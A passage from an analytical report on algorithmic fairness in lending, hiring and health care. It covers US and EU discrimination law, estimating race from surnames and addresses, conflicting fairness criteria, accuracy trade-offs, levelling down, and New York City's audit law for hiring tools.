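| Decide | Set a different threshold for each race | Barred for employment tests and generally for credit | Usually direct discrimination, with an exception for positive action |

**Testing** is the safest use. Under the June opinion, statistics can be one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, although the Office objects to rules that push employers to examine their results by race. Missing data is the practical obstacle. US mortgage lenders have to record race, but Regulation B generally forbids other consumer lenders from asking about it, with narrow exceptions such as formal self-tests. In May 2026 the CFPB cut back a rule on small-business loans, removing prices and reasons for denial from the data lenders must report, which will make it harder for outsiders to test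 those loans for unequal treatment.

US lawyers disagree most about corrections made during training. Reweighing and the reductions method need data on race only in past records. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) argues that developers can often take race into account while removing bias from a model without treating anyone differently because of race. *Ricci* offers some support, since the Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for people of every race. The Office's view of purpose supports the opposite conclusion. A developer who corrects mislabeled records or drops an irrelevant input has a better defense than one who trains a model to reach a chosen racial balance.

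Using group membership to make decisions carries the most legal risk. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores or set different cutoffs on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out separate racial thresholds for a hiring test, even if they would be the most accurate way to equalize error rates. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars lenders from considering race in a decision. Special purpose credit programs offered an exception, but a CFPB rule now forbids using race or sex as criteria for them.

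EU data protection law generally forbids organizations from processing data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. The AI Act added an exception for bias correction, at first only for providers of high-risk systems. Providers could use such data only if strictly necessary, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus extended the exception to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, but kept the test of strict necessity.

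This exception lets an EU lender use the data, but doesn't by itself make a correction lawful. A bank that set a lower credit threshold for one ethnic group would still have to defend it under equality law. In 2011, the EU's highest court took a strict view of equal treatment between the sexes when it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices. EU developers therefore have clearer permission than US developers to look for bias, but no general permission to base decisions on group membership.

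### Estimating race from names and addresses

An organization that doesn't record race can estimate it. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each group with where members of each group live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and that an applicant's area contains 0.01% of all White Americans and 0.04% of all Black Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for White and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for Black. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.016 / (0.006 + 0.016), or about 73%. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

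Regulators have relied on such estimates in major cases. In 2013 Ally, a car-loan company, agreed to pay $98 million after the CFPB and the Justice Department used them to find that minority borrowers paid more.

Using estimates of people's race can distort the disparity an audit measures. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) tested location-based estimates on mortgage applications from people whose race was known. Assigning each person to a race when the probability passed a cutoff generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff. One reason is that the people most confidently classified as Black tend to live in heavily Black neighborhoods and may have lower incomes than Black applicants elsewhere. Counting each person fractionally, for example as 73% Black, tended to understate the disparity. An auditor who uses both methods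 can at least see how much the result depends on the method.

Errors in estimating race that partly cancel out in a group total can still be serious for an individual. LinkedIn uses its estimates only for group totals. A lender that set someone's credit threshold using a 73% probability that they belong to a particular racial group would be making a racial decision based on a guess. Estimating race also doesn't avoid the EU's restrictions on sensitive data, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that those restrictions cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait.

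## What policy texts ask for and what fairness methods can supply

An organization that knows its applicants' race and may lawfully use it still has to decide what a recommendation such as "test for bias" means for its own system. Alvarez and colleagues surveyed both policy texts and technical methods. They cite an inventory of 167 ethical frameworks for automated decisions, only eight of them binding, and an OECD database of more than 800 AI policy initiatives. An earlier review of 84 guidelines found that most endorsed the same principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed on what these meant and how to put them into practice.

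The table pairs the main recommendations with the technical methods that come closest to them.

| Recommendation | Closest method | What the method needs | What no method supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Compare each group's share of the data with its share of the people the system will judge, then collect or reweigh records | Group labels and figures on those people | A decision about which population the data should represent |
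| Bias testing | Compare selection and error rates by group | Group labels, enough cases per group and, for error rates, true outcomes | The choice of measure and the largest acceptable gap |
| Impact assessment | Run the system on past cases and estimate who would lose out | Past records and an estimate of the harm each error does | A judgment about which harms matter and whether to go ahead |
| Diverse teams | None, though dashboards can help non-specialists read test results | Measures that non-specialists understand | The team itself, and its power to change anything |
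| Human oversight | Send uncertain cases to a person | Reliable confidence scores and reviewers' time | The reviewer's judgment and authority |
| Transparency | Standard documents about data and models, and software that explains decisions | Access to the model and records of how developers built it | Willingness to inform people who may sue |
| Redress | Rerun a corrected model on old cases to find the people it harmed | Saved inputs and old versions of the model | Compensation, and someone to hear appeals |

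### What the methods leave to people

Software may help a diverse team understand test results, though it can't assemble the team. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed how often a system suggested vacancies to different groups of invented candidates. Most participants correctly identified the group that fared worst, but on a test of how the dashboard's scores worked, the median result was only 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. Participants' confidence in their understanding reflected their prior familiarity with such measures, not their test results. Recruiters could use a tool like this to look for problems, but an employer should check that they understand the measures before asking them to choose one.

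The closest method to human oversight is a reject option. The model decides the cases it can predict with confidence and passes the rest to a person, who may have information the model lacks. A lender might automatically approve applicants with at least an 85% estimated chance of repaying, refuse those below 60%, and have staff review everyone in between. With a wider middle band, the model makes fewer mistakes but staff spend more time on reviews. The method fails when a model is confident but wrong. The care-management algorithm predicted costs accurately, so a reject option might never have referred a very sick patient to a doctor if that patient's care cost little.

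Developers can describe a dataset in a "datasheet" and a model's purpose and performance in a "model card", but Alvarez and colleagues note that there is no standard way to write these documents. They also point out that a company wants an explanation that meets its legal duty without harming its own interests, while a rejected applicant wants enough detail to challenge the decision. The company's engineers usually choose the explanation method, and that choice partly settles the dispute between the company and the applicant.

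### No metric, threshold or sample size

Policy texts rarely specify how to test for bias, and competent people can test the same data and get different answers. Alvarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which 29 research teams used one dataset to study whether soccer players' skin color affected how many red cards they received. The teams chose different statistical methods, and their results varied widely.

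Even the choice between subtracting and dividing two rates can change which system looks worst. Suppose an employer uses screening software for two jobs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 80% | 5% |
| Selected from group B | 68% | 3% |
| Difference | 12 points | 2 points |
| Ratio of selection rates (B to A) | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of rejection rates (A to B) | 0.63 | 0.98 |

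Job 1 looks worse if an auditor subtracts the selection rates, but Job 2 looks worse if the auditor divides them. Dividing the rejection rates makes Job 1 look worse again. An employer told only to "measure disparities" could choose whichever calculation makes its software look best.

The EU AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" training data but does not define sufficiency, so Alvarez and colleagues expect providers to decide until someone issues more detailed guidance. They also cite a 2021 report in which Balayn and Gürses criticize EU policy documents for relying too heavily on technical correction. According to that report, the documents leave political questions to engineers by not specifying which harms to correct or whose view of acceptable bias should prevail. More precise instructions would partly answer this criticism if someone accountable to the public wrote them.

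### Missing labels and doubtful targets

A typical research dataset records each person's group and outcome. Organizations that use a system often lack one or both. The law bars many US lenders from asking applicants their race, and an employer that buys a résumé screener may have no reliable record of who performed well.

Technical guidance helps only partly with missing group labels. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) requires developers to keep these labels separate from the data the model learns from. A developer could then check a credit model's results for men and women without training the model on gender. But this requirement applies only if the developer can identify the group from the available data.

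Recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Researchers who study COMPAS, the reoffending score, usually count a defendant as a reoffender if police arrested them again within two years. Police don't catch everyone who reoffends, so a model could match the arrest records perfectly and still misjudge people. Alvarez and colleagues note that medical experts also label the same cases inconsistently. A fairness constraint that relies on such records equalizes how often the model disagrees with the records, rather than how often it is wrong about people.

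The methods may also not suit the form of the data. Alvarez and colleagues argue that the AI Act's uniform data rules seem to assume tables of facts about people, though many systems process images or text. Someone checking a text classifier, for example, needs to know that human labelers have tended to mark African American English as offensive.

### How a rule of thumb became a definition

*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of correction methods for hiring, explains that computer scientists often use "bias" to mean any average difference between groups, while psychologists who design employment tests reserve the word for errors that affect groups differently. Under these psychologists' professional guidelines, unequal results are a reason to look for such errors, not proof of them. Hickman and colleagues add that technical researchers have not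 focused on whether their corrections comply with employment law. A developer could therefore adopt a well-tested method, such as separate thresholds by race, that US employers are not legally allowed to use.

The four-fifths rule shows how a legal idea can change on its way into software. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the change to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues. That paper defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favorable outcomes was no more than 80% of the majority's. This differs from the US guidelines in three ways:

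- **Evidence.** Under the guidelines, a low ratio is usually evidence of adverse impact. In the paper, it is disparate impact.
- **Scope.** The guidelines cover employment, while the definition applies to any decision.
- **Comparison.** The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. The definition compares a minority with the majority. If an employer selects 70% of a minority and 50% of the majority, the guidelines' ratio is 0.71, which fails, but the definition's ratio is 1.4, which passes.

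Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One was Audit-AI, from pymetrics, which screened job applicants with games. Its documentation called the threshold "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another tool, Aequitas, applied the same cutoff to other measures, including false-positive rates, which the EEOC guidelines don't cover. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues describe a data scientist who looked for one there and then took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit. Leaving the number out of the software doesn't solve the problem, because people who need one will use whatever number they can find.

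A court would have to answer questions that these tools can't, such as which population to compare. In a case about firefighters in Brooklyn, that might be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The court would also look for statistical significance, which the ratio doesn't measure. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is a passing 0.9, but chance is a very unlikely explanation. The court would then consider business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. A company could therefore win or lose whether its software reports a pass or a failure.

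The ratio is still a useful first check, as long as nobody treats it as conclusive. If the EEOC rescinds the 1978 guidelines, developers may keep using the 80% threshold because it is in their software.

European law is even harder to reduce to a number. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European courts judge discrimination case by case, which is hard to automate. EU law also protects only a fixed list of characteristics. Alvarez and colleagues add that the EU's highest court has not explicitly recognized discrimination based on a combination of them, such as being both older and female. A test could therefore find that a model disadvantages older women while it remains unclear whether they have a legal claim. Yet the American rule of thumb has spread to Europe. Verheyden and colleagues, whose team is partly based in Belgium, included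 a ratio of selection rates in their dashboard because organizations were familiar with it. They note that people typically flag values below 0.8 as discrimination.

### What practitioners do

Fairness methods are freely available, but many people who build models don't use them. In their Dutch survey, Altamirano and colleagues also asked the 73 public-health researchers, most of whom worked at universities, hospitals or government institutes, how they dealt with bias in their own projects:

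| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Checked how sensitive results were to changes in the analysis or subgroup | 67% |
| Examined demographic variables | 53% |
| Discussed bias informally | 52% |
| Used fairness metrics | 14% |
| Had an outside review | 11% |
| Did little or nothing to reduce bias | 72% |
| Did little or no monitoring for fairness | 81% |

The lack of a clear definition of fairness seems a likelier main obstacle than unwillingness to give up accuracy. 58% of respondents said their projects defined fairness minimally or not at all, while only 10% rejected any loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness. The respondents described their own conduct, so actual practice may be worse. They were also researchers, and staff who run a working system in a hospital may behave differently.

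Fan and Wang cite a 2022 study by Madaio and colleagues, which found that practitioners' efforts to compare a system's performance across groups often stalled over which metric to trust, which groups to analyze separately, and how much data was enough. Policy texts usually leave these questions open.

### When a gap calls for action

*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule that recommends correcting the system, collecting more data, monitoring, or doing nothing when a gap has been measured. The recommendation depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to act on, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the group.

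Two invented audits of a lender show why the size of a gap isn't enough:

| | Large audit | Small audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable payers in each group | 2,000 | 50 |
| Approved in group A | 1,800 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Approved in group B | 1,720 (86%) | 43 (86%) |
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2 to 6 points | −9 to 17 points |

The gap in the large audit is probably real, so a lender that considers a two-point gap worth correcting has good reason to act. In the small audit, the whole gap comes from two people, so the lender should collect more data before it changes the model.

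In simulations, Fan and Wang's rule reduced the loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. It produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer real problems. The true gap is known in simulations but not in real audits, so for those Fan and Wang checked whether the recommendation stayed the same when they resampled the data. They acknowledge that a stable recommendation isn't necessarily right morally or legally. The rule can help a company judge whether it has enough data, but the company must still decide how large a gap is worth correcting and how much delay would harm the people affected.

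### Technical standards as a bridge

Standards bodies are trying to turn general duties into steps that engineers can follow. The ISO/IEC draft has organizations:

- set limits on errors before testing, justify them in writing, and express limits on outputs as numbers;
- measure the quality of the data for each group at risk;
- explain any difference in accuracy between groups to the relevant stakeholders;
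- identify the stakeholders involved in the decision, who must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system works.

AI producers and their partners would also have to share information about anything in a system that could cause bias, and justify whatever they withhold for legal reasons. An auditor could check each of these steps more easily than compliance with a general duty of reasonable care. Setting limits in advance also keeps a company from picking one its model happens to meet. But the draft suggests no limit, so a company could set a lenient one. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the role of European standards bodies under the AI Act, points out that the European version of this document is a technical specification, not a full standard.

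The European standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, is unfinished. Companies could eventually use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the standard's drafters aimed to send it to the European Commission by June 15, before public consultation. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026.

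The European bias standard may leave a loophole because its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". A vendor that had specified a system to predict cost might argue that the standard did not cover the gap in illness between Black and White patients with equal scores. The final text could prevent this by requiring companies to justify their specifications.

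A companion standard on risk management also lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

To speed up work on AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) also announced that, as a temporary measure, standards that pass public consultation could skip the usual final vote, with comments held over for the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, companies will get it sooner, but perhaps with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. According to ETUC, a related draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support when its consultation closed in January, though Portail Qualité now lists it as published.

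A proposed international specification for health care would give more specific help to organizations that use AI systems, covering how hospitals identify and address bias when they buy, introduce and monitor them. ETUC reported in February that standards bodies were still voting on whether to start work on it.

None of these documents states how large a gap is too large for a hospital or bank. A single limit for every sector would repeat the mistake that toolmakers made with the four-fifths rule. Regulators who know the harm caused by a wrongly refused loan or a missed diagnosis are better placed to set limits for their own sectors. This would be in line with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2020 recommendation that each sector develop detailed standards.

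## Which disparity to close and what closing it costs

A regulator who sets a limit for lenders must also decide which gap the limit covers, because a lender that closes one gap usually opens another. The cost depends partly on that choice, and researchers disagree about whether fairness has to cost anything.

### Why the criteria conflict

Three quantities determine a group's false-positive rate (FPR). They are the base rate (p), the true-positive rate (TPR) and the precision (PPV), which for a lender is the share of approved applicants who repay. In a group of N applicants:

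1. The lender approves p × TPR × N people who will repay.
2. For each of them, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will default.
3. The group contains (1 − p) × N people who would default. The false-positive rate is the number of defaulters approved, divided by this total.

This gives a formula that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the earlier lending example, precision and the true-positive rate are both 90% in each group, and only the base rates differ:

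- Group A: 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 40%
- Group B: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 15%

The lender can't close this gap without giving up equal precision or equal treatment of reliable payers. Chouldechova's proof that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates uses the same formula. The conflict can be avoided only if the groups have equal base rates or nobody the lender approves defaults.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

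- The scores are calibrated, so that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% turn out to have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The lending example shows why. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate, 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default, both the same across groups. Then:

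0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the lender knows exactly who will repay. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies equally to people who estimate probabilities.

Both proofs responded to the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk, yet a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings were connected. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a cutoff gives both groups the same precision and true-positive rate, the formula makes the false-positive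 rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, so no cutoff could have satisfied both sides.

### The price for the example lender

If the example lender corrects its decisions to meet equalized odds, as described earlier, it makes 100 more loans in B, and all of them default. The approval ratio rises to 0.875, enough to pass the four-fifths rule, but repayment among B's approved borrowers falls from 90% to 77%, and the lender's overall accuracy drops from 86% to 81%.

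The correction also gives the lender a new reason to treat the groups differently. Approved borrowers in B now default more than twice as often as those in A, so the lender may want to charge borrowers in B more. Kleinberg and colleagues warn of this incentive when the same score means different things in different groups.

If the lender only wants to pass the four-fifths rule, it needs to approve 40 more applicants in group B. If it picked them at random from the 400 it had refused, about 34 would default, compared with 100 under equalized odds. It could probably reduce the number of defaults by using its scores to pick them.

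### Small losses and large ones

In some real programs, correcting a disparity has caused almost no loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which an organization could help only a limited number of people. They built a model for each setting, three of them with government agencies. One identified people in Kansas who were at risk of returning to jail and might benefit from mental health support, another picked apartment buildings in California for safety inspections, and the third found students in El Salvador who might drop out. The fourth model used public data on US teachers' crowdfunding requests.

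The uncorrected models identified a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In Kansas, this share, the true-positive rate, was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own cutoff to equalize the true-positive rates, without changing the total number of places. They chose the cutoffs using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. The disparities shrank substantially, while precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

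Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this worked because places were scarce. When a program can help only 500 people, many of those just below the cutoff also need help, so replacing one person with another wastes few places. They expect larger losses in accuracy where an organization selects a bigger share of people, or where predictions are much less accurate for one group. Mortgage lenders approve most applicants, and credit scores are less accurate for minority borrowers, so a bank's correction might reduce accuracy more.

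Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated a substantial loss using data on 3,377 of the Broward County defendants. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime, then simulated a court that detains the riskiest 30% of defendants before trial. With a single risk cutoff, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The table shows the results when the court must also meet a fairness criterion while detaining the same number of people.

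| Criterion | Detainees the single cutoff would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative to the single cutoff. To meet each criterion, the court has to release some higher-risk defendants and detain lower-risk ones in their place. This harms the victims of additional crimes and the low-risk defendants who go to jail.

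### What decides the cost

An organization with a poor model can often improve accuracy and fairness together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examined US property taxes using 26 million home sales. County assessors often have little information about each home, so their estimates tend to fall too close to the average. As a result, owners of cheap homes pay too much tax for what their homes are worth, and owners of expensive homes pay too little. When Smith and colleagues gave simple valuation models more facts about each home, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. When they added public census data to counties' actual assessments, both changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of them.

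These results reflect how much room assessors have to improve. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. Smith and colleagues caution that an office already close to the best achievable accuracy might face a trade-off. The example lender could also improve in principle, since it makes 280 mistakes and Laufer and colleagues' result implies that equal approval rates require only 200.

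The property tax study also used a criterion that doesn't conflict with accuracy, since perfectly accurate valuations would make each home's tax proportional to its value. But better accuracy doesn't guarantee a fairer tax. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive homes appeal their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest. Successful appeals can correct real errors while shifting more of the tax burden onto cheaper homes.

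The choice of criterion matters most for a very accurate model. When base rates differ, equalized odds allows a perfect predictor, but demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, does not. Better data can therefore eliminate the accuracy loss from equalized odds but not from demographic parity. Requiring equal selection rates may also discourage investment in better predictions. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis by Fu and colleagues in which this effect could leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

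Partial corrections usually reduce accuracy less than complete ones. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tested four standard datasets and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable under small and moderate corrections but fell visibly under large ones. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), one method cut the equalized-odds gap on the COMPAS data from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.8%. These results are compatible with the losses that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated, because their study required complete equality and counted violent crimes instead of average accuracy.

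A correction can increase disparity where there was little to begin with. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the same threshold method to data from lending, health care, education and other fields. The method reduced disparity in nine of the 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 points, but increased it in three of the four where they had differed by less than five. The other five large-gap cases no longer failed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on separate data. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to about 16 points. The fairness correction may not account for all of that loss, because Narla chose the new thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, but measured the loss in ordinary accuracy.

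### When the records are biased

Researchers usually measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, so biased records can make a fair model look inaccurate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 240 of them in one group and 120 in the other. A model that identified all 600 reoffenders would appear to make 240 mistakes, while a model that identified only the 360 people police arrested would appear to make none.

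Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this has happened with COMPAS. They trained a model on COMPAS's ratings and required it to label similar shares of Black defendants and other defendants high-risk. Its accuracy fell by 30.9% for Black defendants and 4.5% for the others, but that loss mostly shows how far the model moved from COMPAS's own ratings. When its ratings were checked against records of who reoffended, its mistakes rose from 170 to 252 for Black defendants and from 151 to 172 for the others.

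Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider even the second comparison unreliable because those records depend on whom the police arrest. They cite figures showing that Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of users of illegal drugs in the US but 29% of people arrested for drug offenses. This is a good reason to doubt the measured cost, but it doesn't prove that the true cost is zero, since nobody has a reliable record of who committed crimes. The drug figures also have limited bearing on Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate, which counted only arrests for violent crime, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that bias affects those arrests too.

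The same problem complicates a mortgage study that Khern-am-nuai published with Zou in 2023. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points, and the number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494. Overall accuracy fell by only about three points, but the false-positive rate rose by 362%. The data recorded lenders' decisions, not repayment, so a "false positive" was someone whom the model approved and a lender had refused. Some of these people would probably have defaulted, since Bhutta and colleagues traced most of the racial gap in denials to applicants' finances, but Khern-am-nuai and Zou could not measure how many.

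### Levelling down

A lender can also close a gap without helping anyone. The example lender would pass the four-fifths rule if it approved 750 people in A instead of 800 and changed nothing in B. If it chose the 50 extra applicants to reject at random, about 45 of them would have repaid.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down", meaning harm to a better-off group that does nothing to help the worse-off one. The term comes from an objection in moral philosophy to valuing equality for its own sake, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit. Standard fairness methods can level down because they look for the most accurate model in which two groups' rates match, and matching them with the least loss of accuracy often involves worsening one group's rate.

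In medicine, levelling down can cost lives. Suppose a screening model finds 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B:

| | Found in A | Found in B | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Equality by lowering A | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Equality by meeting halfway | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| A minimum of 80 in each group | 90 | 80 | 30 |

A test that measured only the gap would rank the last option below either kind of equality, even though it misses the fewest cancers.

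Levelling down has also happened in a deployed system. As part of a legal settlement, Meta built software to reduce differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real ads. The software reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

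Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group, so that a developer has to improve results for the worse-off group and gains nothing by harming the other. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, puts this into practice. In one example with medical images of skin, it looks for the most accurate classifier that finds at least 70% of cases in each group. One drawback is that a model that finds more cases usually raises more false alarms. A minimum also doesn't ensure equality, since a model that found 95% of cases in one group and 70% in the other would pass.

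Some alternatives to strict equality still allow groups to be made worse off. A developer could require that an equal share of each group be well enough off, but *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a model could satisfy this by lowering the share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* instead combines equality with a baseline for each group, below which that group may not fall. A hospital that used current performance as the baseline could narrow the gap only by improving care for the worse-off group.

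An organization with a fixed number of places, however, can't help more people in one group without helping fewer in another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that limited resources make unavoidable from those that a fairness method adds unnecessarily. When the Kansas program reached more Black people in need, it had to give fewer of its 500 places to white people. The case for this transfer between groups depends on whether the original distribution was fair. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection applies to losses that help nobody. They conclude that developers can rarely justify such losses, partly because developers seldom measure the relevant harms and benefits.

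### A criterion for each sector

Comparing selection rates makes most sense in hiring, because employers seldom have a trustworthy record of who would have performed well and so can't calculate error rates with much confidence. Hays and colleagues note that US disparate-impact cases about jobs, credit and housing usually depend on differences in selection rates. Chouldechova also considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where an organization may want proportional hiring or the law may require it. But a gap in selection rates for a particular job is a reason to examine the screening criteria, not to adjust scores by race.

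Lenders have better records because they learn whether approved borrowers repay. They should check that a score predicts repayment equally well in each group and that reliable payers in each group have similar chances of approval (the true-positive rate). Equalizing false-positive rates is a poor goal for loans, since it may require a lender to make loans that will default, which hurts borrowers too. The true-positive rate is hard to measure because lenders have to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. It can also differ between groups simply because their mixes of risk differ.

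The example lender passes both checks suggested for loans, but its approval rates still differ by 20 points. It should look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap and for better information about B's applicants. Any part of the gap that comes from real differences in applicants' finances needs a remedy outside the lending model.

In health care, the right criterion depends on what happens after a positive result. If patients get help, the worst mistake is usually to miss someone who needs it. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore favor equal true-positive rates in programs that offer assistance. A hospital should also set a minimum rate so that it doesn't reach equality by missing more patients. Equal selection rates would be a mistake for a disease that is more common in one group. If a positive result can lead to an unnecessary psychiatric assessment or invasive procedure, false positives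 matter too. The hospital has to measure both true-positive and false-positive rates against patients' need for care, not the cost of their care.

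## Whether audits and human reviewers change outcomes

Once an employer or hospital has decided which disparity matters, it still needs someone to measure it and someone who can act on the result. Policymakers rely mostly on bias audits to measure disparities and on human reviewers to act on them. New York City has enforced an audit law for hiring software since July 2023, so there is now a record of how employers responded. The evidence on human reviewers, which comes from experiments and a large Danish job portal, is mixed.

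### What New York City's audit law requires

Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer does at least one of three things:

- It relies entirely on the tool's output.
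- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a different conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. Dividing each group's selection rate, 50% for men and 40% for women, by the higher rate gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the tool produces scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each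 group that scored above the median.

The summary must include these rates and ratios and the number of applicants the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An employer doesn't need an audit if its recruiters give some other criterion as much weight as the score and never use the score to overrule a different conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check this because they can't see how much weight recruiters give the score. Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of covered software and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

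### Few audits and little enforcement

Wright and colleagues looked for audits from 391 employers. They found only 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to Gerchick and colleagues. They couldn't tell how many employers had broken the law, because an employer with no audit may have decided that its software wasn't covered. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

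Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. They found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some employers without a successor report may have stopped using the tool. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

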